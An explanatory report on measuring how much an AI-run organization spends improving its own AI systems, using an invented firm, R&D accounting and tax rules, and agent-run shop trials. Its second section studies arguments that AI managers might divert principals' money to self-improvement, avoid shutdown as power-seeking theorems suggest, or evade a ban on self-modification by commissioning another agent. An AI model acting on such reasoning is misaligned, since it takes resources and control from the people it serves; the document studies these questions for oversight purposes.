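# How much an AI-run organization spends on improving its own AI systems

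## What is being measured and why

An organization's *self-improvement share* is the fraction of its spending, or of its computing use, that goes to making its own AI systems more capable. The share matters most in an *AI-run organization*, which is a firm, agency or other body in which AI systems make most operating and budget decisions. The systems that allocate the money there may also be improved with part of it. The organization's *principals* are the people it exists to serve and answer to, such as owners, funders, citizens, or customers who commissioned a piece of work. Most principals see little more than the bills and the results.

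### An invented firm

Suppose a pension fund owns a firm called Ostler, which answers passengers' questions and settles refund claims for a national railway. The railway pays Ostler $125 million a year. AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, run the firm and set its budget. Ostler spends $100 million a year, of which $20 million goes to phone lines, data licences, insurance and a few human lawyers. The other $80 million buys *compute*, the computing power that AI systems use. Ostler uses this compute in five ways.

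| Use of compute | What it means at Ostler | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Answering passengers | $40 million |
| Tailoring a model for a customer | Teaching a model the railway's fares and refund rules | $10 million |
| Running its own agents | Bookkeeping, planning, writing software | $10 million |
| Experiments | Testing ideas for better models | $15 million |
| Training its next model | The run that produces next year's model | $5 million |

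Training the next model is clearly self-improvement, and answering passengers clearly isn't, but some uses are harder to classify. The railway requested and paid for the tailored model, but Ostler can also use the refund cases it collected while building it to train the next model. Accountants call such spending a *joint cost* because it produces two benefits and cannot be traced to either alone.

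Ostler's own agents pose a different problem. Some do the bookkeeping, and others write code for experiments. A firm with human researchers would pay salaries for writing that code and record the salaries as research spending. Ostler records the same work as a charge for running a model, next to the charge for bookkeeping.

### Training, inference and experiments

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers. *Training* is computation that changes them. It usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the text in a huge collection. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as the railway's past refund decisions. *Inference* is running a trained model to produce output, without changing its parameters. It is external when the output goes to customers and internal when the organization uses the output itself.

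Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, blurs this division. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop of generating, evaluating and updating. Suppose Ostler gives its model 100 refund cases and has it write eight answers to each. Generating those 800 answers is all inference, and a checker then scores them. In one common method, the training program subtracts the case's average from each answer's score and divides the result by the spread of the eight scores. If two of the eight are right, each right answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the program adjusts the model's parameters to make the right answers more likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every weight is zero, and Ostler has paid for eight answers that don't change the model.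 The loop then repeats with new answers, because the old ones came from a model that has since changed.

Writing the answers takes most of the time in each step. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements ranging from about 70% to over 90%. Their own tests gave 49% on ordinary production-style requests and 58% when the model reasoned at greater length. Longer answers increase the share. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model, and more than 95% once the limit on answer length doubled. These are all shares of clock time, and they overstate the share of arithmetic because chips that generate text spend much of the time waiting for memory or for the longest answer in the batch to finish.

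Reinforcement learning generates answers with the same inference software that serves customers, so a ledger with one line for "training" and one for "inference" could put most of its cost on the wrong line. A usable measure has to sort computation by its purpose. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose such a scheme in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They count the answers generated in reinforcement learning as internal inference, along with tests and internal coding agents, and then ask which of that work makes models more capable.

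*Experiments* are the trial runs, failed runs and tests that a developer uses to learn how to build a better model. The *final training run* produces the model that is released. *R&D compute* covers both, along with generating training data and evaluating models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) put final runs at 10% to 23% of R&D compute spending at three AI companies.

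*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a small project that adapted existing models to Cantonese. The reinforcement stage took 1,697 chip-hours, or 2,472 with the failed attempts, compared with 327 for all the other stages together. Someone else had already done the original pretraining, so the ratio would not hold for a model trained from scratch. The failed attempts are more informative than the ratio, because they made up nearly a third of the stage's total and a count of successful runs alone would omit them.

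### The fraction

Anyone who wants Ostler's self-improvement share has to choose what goes on top of the fraction and what goes underneath.

| Counted as self-improvement | Amount | Share of all spending ($100m) | Share of compute ($80m) | Share of revenue ($125m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next model only | $5m | 5% | 6% | 4% |
| Next model and experiments | $20m | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| The same, plus its own agents | $30m | 30% | 38% | 24% |
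| The same, plus tailoring | $40m | 40% | 50% | 32% |

The same firm can therefore report anything from 4% to 50% for the same year without making a false entry. Counting only the next model is too narrow because most of the learning happens in experiments, but including all the agents and all the tailoring is too broad because it treats bookkeeping and the railway's order as self-improvement. The $20 million for the next model and experiments is a reasonable core, and an auditor would add the part of the agents' work that supports it. Dean and Larsen go further and count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. They concede that a precise definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases.

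The denominators suit different questions. Total spending suits an owner who wants to know where the budget went. Compute is closer to what the machines did, because it leaves out costs such as the phone bill. Revenue is the usual choice for comparing industries, where research and development spending divided by sales is called *R&D intensity*. But revenue moves with prices. If the railway bargained its fee down to $100 million, the core share would rise from 16% to 20% of revenue with no change in what Ostler does. The share of revenue can also exceed 100% at a firm living on investors' money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, had compute and infrastructure costs of $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 against revenue of $16.286 billion, so any share of compute there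 falls by almost half when restated as a share of revenue.

One weakness of measuring a share of compute is that the share can fall even when spending on better models stays the same. If passenger traffic doubled and the cost of serving rose from $40 million to $80 million, Ostler's core share would fall from 25% to 17%, though it would still be spending $20 million on better models. An outsider worried about how fast the systems improve therefore needs the dollar amount as well as the percentage.

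The answer also depends on the unit. Denain and Wu warn that money spent and operations performed give different results, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. If Ostler's chips work at 30% of their peak speed in the final run and at 15% in experiments, a final run that takes a quarter of the R&D compute money performs 40% of the R&D operations. Chip-hours give a result closer to money than to operations, since an idle chip still costs rent.

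### Why principals care

A high share can be good news. Suppose Ostler's $20 million produces a model that halves the cost of answering passengers. That saves $20 million a year, so the pension fund recovers its money within a year. If the new model is only 5% cheaper to run, it saves $2 million a year and would need ten years to pay back the investment, but it will be out of use long before then. The share is the same in both cases. In the second, the agents may have made an honest mistake, or they may have been building up their own systems at the fund's expense.

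Human managers also hold back compute from customers. In an interview quoted in Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, described "a level of compute for model development that we will not go below", even when that makes customers harder to serve. Shareholders who invested in the company for its future models may well want this, but customers who run into a usage limit may not.

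Principals can thus disagree with each other. Ostler's railway pays a fixed fee, so a cheaper model benefits the pension fund first and the railway only when the contract comes up for renewal. The problem is wider at Anthropic, a public benefit corporation whose *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose. A level of self-improvement spending that serves one of these may not serve the others.

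The wider public has a further reason to ask about this spending. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) says that because AI models can do AI research, better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. If AI systems keep building better AI systems that do the same faster, the process is called *recursive self-improvement*. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) wants AI companies to report regularly how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and customers, and outside auditors to check the reports. Lifland wants to slow the development of the most capable systems, and by that standard the share spent on AI research could be too high even if every investor is content with it.

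### AI companies as a stand-in

No large organization is yet wholly AI-run, and the nearest cases are small. The startup Skyfall AI uses a network of agents called Steve-001 to run three digital businesses it bought, while a human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that one business more than doubled its monthly revenue, another is about 3% below its level at purchase, and the third is too new to judge. Andon Labs began with an AI-run vending machine in Anthropic's office and had AI-run stores and cafes within a year, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*.

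Some improvements to an organization's AI systems would hardly show up in spending figures. At Skyfall, two agents kept handing the same website update back and forth. The agent network eventually changed its own rules and now has a coordinating agent that settles such disputes. This made the system more capable without requiring a new model.

The closest stand-ins with budgets large enough to study are frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models. They have all five of Ostler's uses of compute, and their models already do part of the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Alphabet's figure that AI generates half of the new code at Google.

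The stand-in can mislead in several ways, the most important being that humans still set the budgets. Anthropic held daily meetings to divide compute between model development, internal use and customers, according to the notes to Invest Like the Best's *Krishna Rao* (2026). Its human founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most stockholder matters, and human trustees can elect a majority of the board. A high share at such a company is therefore evidence of what its human managers want, but very weak evidence of what AI managers would choose.

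Ostler's business also differs from an AI company's. An AI company sells access to its models, so a better model is a better product. Ostler uses models as tools, so a share that is ordinary at an AI company could be extravagant there. AI companies also still pay human researchers, whose salaries count toward the share of all spending but not the share of compute. As agents take over that work, its cost moves from payroll to internal inference, so the share of compute would rise even if the company did no more research.

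Chan and colleagues propose a survey that would show when a human-run AI company is becoming an AI-run one. It would ask staff how much AI took part in particular high-stakes decisions, including how to divide compute between teams. They rate its feasibility as low to moderate, partly because each company would have to define which decisions count as high-stakes, and they note that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

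### Kinds of evidence

Logs of computing jobs would be the most direct evidence, because they record what the chips ran. Chan and colleagues rate this data as highly sensitive, though they think AI companies already track it closely for planning. Many leading companies stopped publishing even their pretraining compute in 2024. Company filings are easier to obtain, and false statements in them carry legal penalties, but they report spending totals in categories that mix several uses. Tax law, accounting standards and official statistics already contain tested definitions of research, which can settle some edge cases. Cost allocation theory deals with the remaining joint costs, such as the cost of Ostler's tailored model.

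Organizations can game any of these measures once something depends on it. Outsiders can judge how far organizations relabel ordinary spending, and so how much they should discount a reported share, from past cases in which a tax credit or rule made money depend on the label "research".

Whether a given share is too high is a separate question. Research spending in other industries gives a rough sense of what is normal. Economic models can estimate how much spending would be profitable, including when rivals are spending too, and trials that put AI systems in charge of budgets test whether they overspend on themselves. Capability tests and studies of research speed measure the improvement itself, so they can detect gains that cost little, such as Skyfall's new coordinating agent. They may also show whether a rising share gives any warning before progress accelerates. The record of earlier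 caps, earmarks and staged funding shows what has tended to happen when principals try to limit spending.

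## Why AI managers might overspend on their own systems: arguments and trials

### Almost any goal is a reason to improve

An AI manager might spend money on improving itself even if it did not value its own growth. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that any system pursuing a goal has a reason to improve itself, because a better algorithm or faster learning helps with everything it does afterwards. Omohundro called this a drive, one of the "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro added that a capable system would treat a ban on changing itself as another obstacle, and might build a second agent to do the forbidden work. Ostler's agents, if told not to train models, could pay an outside firm to train one.

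Bostrom (2012) put the idea more generally in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that a few intermediate aims, including survival, better thinking, better technology and more resources, improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this the *instrumental convergence* thesis.

Bostrom also acknowledged that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and that an agent that has to pay for intelligence may prefer less of it. Ostler, for example, could rent a better model from an AI company instead of building one. Bostrom expects an agent to value self-improvement very highly in the special case where its goal is nearly unlimited and it could become the first superintelligence, which is far from the situation of a refund desk.

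So the thesis implies that an AI manager has a reason to spend something on itself, as a good human manager also would. Agents would overspend only if they valued different things from their principals. Suppose Ostler's agents could spend the year's $25 million surplus, which would otherwise go to the pension fund, on research that makes their answers slightly better and saves $10 million before the new model goes out of use. Agents that cared about the fund's return would decline, since the fund would lose $15 million. Agents rewarded only for good answers would go ahead, because they have no other use for the surplus. In Bostrom's example, an agent told to make 32 paperclips keeps acquiring resources to recheck its count as long as it has no use for them that it values more.

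A difference in time horizon can have the same effect. If the fund plans to close Ostler in three years, research that costs $20 million and saves $4 million a year is worth only $12 million to the fund. Agents that plan eight years ahead would value it at $32 million.

### What the theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. Their model has a finite set of states, actions that move an agent between them, and a reward for each state. The agent follows an optimal policy, which is a rule for acting that collects the most reward over time. They define the power of a state *s* as

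POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit. The average is over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has been shut down gets only one draw, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to one other state gets the higher of two draws, so its power is 2/3.

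The main results come from counting. Suppose an agent can either be shut down or settle in one of three other states, and each of the four states has a different reward. Shutdown has the highest reward in six of the 24 possible assignments, so an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward avoids shutdown in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove a more general version. Under certain conditions on the environment, if one branch contains a copy of all the options in another, at least as many reshufflings of any reward function favour the larger branch as favour the smaller. For one small environment, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the lower bound on the fraction of reshufflings that favour avoiding shutdown from half to three-quarters.

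A more capable model can do more, but training it uses up money that would also keep options open. Once Ostler has spent $20 million on a model, it can't pay that money to the fund or put it into phone lines, so the branch with the better model need not contain a copy of the other and may not be the larger one. An agent that wanted to keep its options open might just hoard cash. The proofs also cover only optimal behaviour in finite environments, and Turner and colleagues offer the step from keeping options open to accumulating resources as a conjecture.

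### From useful to pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent need not pursue everything that would serve its goals. Money would help most people get most of what they want, yet few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Ostler's agents might likewise want a better model but still care enough about the pension fund to stop spending at a sensible amount.

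Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents by counting reward functions. If the shutdown state were replaced with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave, the same counting argument would imply that most agents choose to count sheep forever. A sensible agent would presumably treat all those states as much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards rather than pick them at random, but they think it may be hard to find rewards that avoid the problem.

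Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis but warns that it may predict little, because options can't always be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. For example, whether $20 million in cash gives Ostler more power than a better model depends on Ostler's goals. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

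*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers part of this criticism. It argues that human override hinders an agent whatever its goal, so the argument needs no assumption about how goals are distributed. But it concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to make a prediction. Size matters for a budget, since an incentive to spend more on oneself could mean an extra 1% or an extra 30%.

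### Successors with other goals

Ostler's agents would be paying for a system that replaces them. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that a capable AI would have the same reasons to fear a more capable successor as humans have to fear advanced AI. "Fear" here means only that the AI acts as if it were afraid.

The argument starts from the fact that training can leave a system pursuing something that merely went along with the rewarded result. Salib cites an agent that was rewarded for opening chests in a world where keys were scarce. In a new world with plenty of keys, it kept collecting more keys than it could use. Similarly, a system rewarded for making paperclips could come to value bending metal. If it trained a better successor on the same reward, the successor might find that casting is faster and come to value casting instead. The successor would make more paperclips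 but would not pursue the first system's goal. To prevent this, the first system would have to find its real goal among billions of parameters and transfer it, which Salib thinks is about as hard for an AI as for people. Even exact copies may compete with each other, if each values only the metal it bends itself.

Salib argues that whether an AI system holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the danger, and making a successor share its goals. Salib expects recognizing the danger to come first and making a successor share its goals to come last, because most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment, the problem of giving AI the intended goals. A system that develops in this order would see the danger before it could improve itself, and would wait. Salib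 therefore predicted that progress would level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". AI models now do part of the research on their successors, but humans direct it.

One decent reply is that faster chips and better software tools carry much less risk of changing a system's goals than retraining does. Salib accepts that hardware is a relatively safe route, though a very large increase in speed might still change a system's priorities. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* points out that each generation only has to align a slightly more capable successor, not one vastly smarter than itself, and that AI systems may find other AI systems easier to interpret than humans do.

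Omohundro also expected AI systems to be cautious and study themselves closely before changing anything. Such caution might affect what agents buy more than how much they spend. Ostler's agents could put off the $5 million training run and instead buy faster chips or run experiments to test whether a successor would keep their goals. An auditor who counted only training runs would wrongly conclude that the agents were spending less on improving themselves.

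### Growth without a motive

Caution would also have to be nearly universal, because if 99 of 100 AI-run firms hold back, the one that doesn't may outgrow them. This *selection argument* does not depend on any AI system wanting power or even wanting to improve. In his 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Andrew Critch imagines companies that automate their management, outcompete the others and trade increasingly among themselves, until people can no longer steer the resulting economy. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues make the related argument that competition pushes firms and states to replace people with AI, and that institutions have less reason to serve people they no longer depend on.

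Selection could raise the self-improvement share even if no firm changes its policy. Suppose that, of 100 firms of equal size, ten put 30% of their spending into their own AI systems and grow by 10% a year, while the other 90 put in 5% and grow by 2%. After 30 years the ten account for just over half of the firms' combined spending, and the share of that spending that goes to self-improvement has risen from 7.5% to about 18%.

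The result assumes that spending on self-improvement adds more to a firm's growth than it takes away. Selection favours whatever makes firms grow, and a firm that rents the best available model may grow faster than one that builds its own. Taxes, break-ups and diminishing returns can slow the leading firms. The argument is also weaker for a public agency with no competitors. Heavy spending in a competitive industry may have an innocent explanation, since owners may want it to keep up with rivals.

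### Trials with small businesses

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) says that the philosophical criticisms do not remove the safety concern but "change the empirical burden". Trials of AI agents with real budgets are the obvious source of evidence, and there have been several small ones.

A Claude model called Claudius ran the vending machine that Andon Labs set up in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Its instructions in *Project Vend*, quoted by Willison, told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. It could also search the web and keep notes, The Decoder reports. It lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their value.

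For a second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models and opened shops in New York and London. It also gave Claudius more tools, including payment links to collect money before ordering, and added an AI "chief executive" named Seymour Cash to increase the pressure on Claudius to perform. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, according to The Decoder, and the business became profitable. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the management together, so the profit doesn't show what a better model alone was worth. Claudius also didn't choose the upgrade or pay for it.

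Andon Labs had already built a simulated version, *Vending-Bench* (2025). The agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day, orders snacks and drinks by email and sets prices. Its score is its final net worth. The best model in the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged about $2,200, against $844 for a human who tried it once, but even the best models had some runs that failed. *Vending-Bench 2* extended the simulation to a full year, and an "Arena" version has agents compete with each other. In these simulations, the agent cannot buy a better model or train itself.

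The most independent of these agents may be Luna, which runs Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in 2026. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and left the rest to Luna, which posted job listings and held phone interviews, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) lists its work as hiring, stock, prices, customers and suppliers, but does not mention choosing or retraining its own model. Its best-known mistake was ordering too many candles (Bloomberg Law, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). An agent that can hire people could in principle pay a programmer to write it better tools, but the people Luna hired were shop staff.

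Skyfall AI's Steve-001 came closest to improving itself when it added its coordinating agent, but nothing suggests that this took a noticeable part of the budget.

None of these agents is known to have been able to spend its business's money on a more capable version of itself, so the trials do not test whether AI managers overspend on their own systems. Claudius would have been a poor test anyway, because it was instructed to make a profit, and every dollar it spent on itself would have counted against that goal.

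A proper test would not be hard to build. An agent running a simulated shop could choose each week between buying stock, paying out cash and paying for a stronger model. The experimenters would first measure how much the stronger model adds to sales, so that they can work out the most profitable amount to spend, and then see whether the agent spends more. They could run the test with instructions that reward profit and again with instructions that reward only sales, and vary how long the shop will stay open. They would also have to keep outsiders from influencing the agent, because a persuasive salesman could cause overspending unrelated to the agent's own goals. Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that customers quickly manipulated a similar vending machine in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom.

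## Legal, accounting and statistical definitions of research and development

To test whether AI managers overspend on themselves, an auditor needs a rule for which costs count. Statisticians, accountants and tax authorities already define a related category, research and development (R&D). The auditor could borrow one of their definitions, and a company could hardly object to one it already uses on its tax return. But the definitions differ, and one of them, read literally, would put Ostler's R&D at zero.

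### The OECD's five criteria

Official R&D statistics around the world follow the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), a guide from an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD still lists the 2015 edition as the current one. R&D in the manual means creative and systematic work to increase the stock of knowledge and to devise new applications of it. A project has to meet five criteria at once:

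- *Novel*: it aims at findings that are new to the business and not already in use in its industry.
- *Creative*: it rests on original ideas and goes beyond routine changes.
- *Uncertain*: nobody can tell at the outset exactly what the result will be, or how much time and money it will take.
- *Systematic*: it has a plan and a budget, and leaves records.
- *Transferable or reproducible*: other researchers could use or repeat the results, even if the firm keeps them secret.

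Failed experiments count too, as long as the project meets the criteria.

The creativity criterion is hard to apply to an AI-run organization because the OECD regards human input as inherent to creativity and requires every R&D project to have a researcher. Ostler's only human staff are a few lawyers, so on a literal reading it does no R&D, regardless of what it discovers. The rule is meant to exclude routine changes, so a statistician could reasonably treat a research agent as a researcher. Until the OECD settles the point, though, a firm that replaces its researchers with agents could report less R&D even if the amount it does has increased.

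Only part of Ostler's $5 million final training run may count as R&D. The manual discusses a similar case, the first of a new line of icebreakers, which teaches its builders something but is also used to break ice. Only the extra cost due to its experimental nature counts as R&D. If a run with last year's method would have cost Ostler $4 million, and an untested method adds $1 million, only the $1 million is R&D. The statistics would then omit four-fifths of the run's cost, even though the run is the clearest case of self-improvement in Ostler's budget.

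The manual is more helpful on the $10 million that Ostler spends tailoring a model for the railway. Customizing software for a particular use is not R&D unless it adds knowledge that significantly improves the base program. Teaching the model the railway's fares would therefore not count as R&D, but work on refund cases might if Ostler learned from it how to build a better model for everyone.

### Company accounts

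US companies follow the standards of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). Its main R&D standard, ASC 730, defines research as a planned search for new knowledge that may lead to a new or significantly better product or process. Development turns such knowledge into a plan or design. Companies must *expense* R&D, subtracting the whole cost from profit in the year they incur it. But they can *capitalize* equipment that has other future uses, recording it as an asset and spreading its cost over several years. The part of that cost attributable to research use still counts as R&D. ASC 730 excludes routine improvements to existing products and ordinary adaptation to one customer's needs.

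Software has further rules, including a set for "internal-use" software. This category includes programs that customers use over the internet without receiving a copy, so an AI model that a company sells through the cloud could count as internal-use software even if only outsiders use it.

FASB revised its rules on accounting for internal software on September 18, 2025, as Lugo reported in *FASB Unveils New Rules Streamlining Internal Software Accounting for Modern Development Methods*. The old rules required companies to start capitalizing costs once a preliminary project stage was over, according to IAS Plus, an accounting site run by Deloitte. Bonadio's *FASB Issues ASU 2025-06* lists the two conditions that replace the stages: management has committed to funding the project, and the company will probably finish it and use the software as intended. The second condition may not be met if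 the software has novel or unproven features that coding and testing have not yet settled, or if its performance requirements are still undecided or likely to change substantially.

A frontier training run would often fail this test, because the developer finds out how well the model works only by training and testing it. A small run with a familiar method could pass. Crowe's *FASB Revises Internal-Use Software Cost Guidance* quotes FASB as expecting the change to reduce capitalization for some cloud software. According to Quantify's *ASU 2025-06*, the new rules become compulsory for financial years beginning after December 15, 2027, but companies may adopt them earlier, so two AI companies can legitimately use different rules until then. FASB left the rules for software that companies sell as copies unchanged. KPMG reports that there was no consensus on a single accounting model for both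 kinds of software, so an AI model that customers download may be accounted for differently from the same model in the cloud.

Companies in most other large economies follow international standards. The IASB's *International Accounting Standard 38 Intangible Assets* (2004), or IAS 38, draws a sharper line between research and development. Research is original, planned investigation to gain new scientific or technical knowledge, and companies always expense it. Development applies knowledge to a plan or design for something new or substantially better, before commercial use begins. A company must capitalize it from the moment it can demonstrate six things:

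1. Finishing the asset is technically feasible.
2. The company intends to finish it and use or sell it.
3. The company is able to use or sell it.
4. It will probably bring future economic benefits, and the company can show how.
5. The company has the resources to finish the work.
6. The company can measure the cost reliably.

If the company can't separate research from development, it has to treat the whole project as research. In the IASB's example, a firm spends 1,000 on a new process but meets the conditions only for the last month, when it spends 100. The firm records the 100 as an asset and the other 900 as an expense, which it can never add to the asset later. Ostler's $15 million of experiments would similarly be an expense, while the $5 million final run could be an asset if Ostler already knew the design worked.

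Replacing people with models can also change how a company accounts for training. IAS 38 requires companies to expense staff training because employees can leave and take what they have learned with them. That reason doesn't apply to a model, so teaching it the refund rules could create an asset, even though teaching a clerk the same rules at the same cost would be an expense.

### Tax law in the United States and Britain

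The US offers a tax credit to companies that increase their research. Under the Internal Revenue Code's *Credit for Increasing Research Activities*, or Section 41, qualifying research has to pass three tests:

1. Its costs are domestic research costs under Section 174A, a separate rule on deductions.
2. It seeks technological information that should help develop a new or improved product, process or piece of software.
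3. Substantially all of it is a process of experimentation to improve function, performance, reliability or quality.

*Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*, a US federal regulation published in the eCFR, defines "substantially all" as at least 80%, by cost or another consistent measure. Once experimentation reaches 80% of a project, the rest of the project's research can also count. If Ostler's $5 million final run only carries out a settled design, the $15 million of experiments makes up 75% of the project, and the project as a whole does not qualify, though a component such as a new data filter might still qualify separately. If the final run cost only $3.5 million, experimentation would make up 81% and the full $18.5 million could qualify.

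Novelty is easier to show here than under the Frascati Manual. The company only has to show that the information available to it doesn't establish whether it can build something, how to build it, or what design to use. Its work can meet this test even if skilled professionals already know the answer.

Two examples in the regulation fit AI agents well. In the first, a company has done no research because it picks a standard method for spreading requests across its servers and tests no alternatives. In the second, existing methods don't meet the company's needs, and designing and testing several new ones counts as research. By the same logic, agents that write themselves new instructions and adopt them without testing have done no research, but agents that test 20 versions to resolve a technical uncertainty might have, even if they end up with the same instructions.

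Some costs of qualifying research do not qualify themselves. Section 41 covers wages, supplies, 65% of most payments to outside researchers, and some rented computers. Ostler pays its agents no wages, and supplies exclude equipment that loses value over time, such as chips, which leaves rented computers. Under a 1989 regulation, their cost qualifies only if someone else owns and operates the computer, it is located off the company's premises, and the company is not its main user. The Tax Adviser's *R&D credits and the computer rental rules time forgot* points out that nobody has revised these conditions since, and that a cloud customer may not know who else was using the same servers. If Ostler did its $20 million of research on a widely shared cloud, much of the cost might qualify. If it rented a cluster for its own exclusive use, or bought the chips, almost none of it would.

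*IRS Revises Form 6765 Instructions for OBBBA* (Schiavone, Alspaugh-Simmons and Shah, 2026) describes a new section of the credit form in which some claimants will break down their claims by product, process or piece of software for tax years beginning after 2025. This breakdown could separate research on a company's own agents from research on its products, but tax returns are confidential, so principals would have to ask the company for a copy.

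Section 174A of the Internal Revenue Code, *Domestic Research or Experimental Expenditures*, governs the ordinary deduction from taxable income and is much broader. It treats any spending on software development as research. The IRS's *Guidance on Amortization of Specified Research or Experimental Expenditures under Section 174* (2023) applies this whether or not the work is experimental. The guidance dates from an earlier version of the law, which had the same wording on software. An agent that writes ordinary bookkeeping software for Ostler would be doing research by this definition.

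According to BDO's *IRS Releases Substantive Guidance on the Treatment of Research and Experimental Expenditures*, the IRS guidance excludes databases from software and covers little besides material upgrades once software is released. A trained model is hard to classify because it is a huge file of numbers that a program reads. Software seems the more natural category, because the numbers determine what the system does, but a set of synthetic training examples looks much more like a database.

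Britain's tax relief sets a stricter test of novelty than Section 41. A project has to seek an advance in science or technology for the field as a whole, and to resolve an uncertainty that a competent professional in the field could not readily settle. The work can still qualify if a rival has already made the same advance but kept it as a trade secret. For accounting periods beginning on or after April 1, 2023, companies can claim for cloud computing and data licences that they use in R&D, although a licence that lets the company resell the data doesn't qualify. Eligibility doesn't depend on who else uses the servers, so Ostler's exclusive cluster, which would fail in the US, could qualify in Britain.

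### The 2025 System of National Accounts

The System of National Accounts (SNA) is the international standard for compiling national accounts, which measure whole economies. Its 1993 version began to treat software as investment, and its 2008 version did the same for R&D. The UN Statistical Commission adopted the latest version in March 2025, and most countries will need several more years to implement it. This version classifies AI as a type of software that countries can show separately, and it recognizes data as an asset if a producer uses it for more than a year. Statisticians usually value software and data that a firm makes for itself by adding up what they cost to make.

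This is the only definition that mentions AI, but it doesn't require the work to be novel, so it covers both the railway's tailored model and Ostler's next model. It also produces totals for industries and countries, from which a pension fund can't learn anything about a single firm.

### Six activities compared

The entries below are interpretations, and a court or an auditor could disagree with several of them. Most of the rules predate today's AI models. The table assumes that a human researcher takes part where the Frascati Manual requires one, and that the work takes place in the country whose tax law applies.

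| Activity | Frascati Manual | US accounts | IAS 38 | Section 41 credit | Section 174A | UK relief | 2025 SNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Experimental part only | Expense until success is probable, then asset | Asset if all six conditions hold | If part of experimentation | Yes, if a model is software | Until the uncertainty ends | AI software |
| Reinforcement learning | If the method is new | As for pretraining | As for pretraining | If part of experimentation | Yes, if a model is software | If it advances the field | AI software |
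| Fine-tuning for one client | Only if it improves the base model | Usually not R&D | Usually a cost of the contract | No | Depends on the contract | Rarely | AI software, if lasting |
| Synthetic data generation | Within an R&D project | Follows the project | Follows the project | Within experimentation | Unclear | Within an R&D project | Data |
| Safety evaluation | New methods, or within an R&D project | R&D before release | Follows the project | Before release, unless routine | Before release | New methods, or within an R&D project | Part of the model's cost |
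| Rewriting an agent's instructions or tools | Rarely | Usually an ordinary expense | Usually an ordinary expense | Only with tested alternatives | Tools yes, instructions unclear | Rarely | Tools, if lasting |

The more certain a developer is that a pretraining run will work, the less of the run's cost counts as R&D in official statistics, and the more likely the developer is to record that cost as an asset in its accounts. A company that masters a training method could therefore report less R&D each year while training larger models.

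An organization that invents a way to detect deception in its models is doing R&D under most of these rules, even if the test makes no model more capable. A principal who treated the R&D figure as the share spent on self-improvement would therefore be including safety evaluation that might justify slowing development of the next model.

### New work and self-serving work

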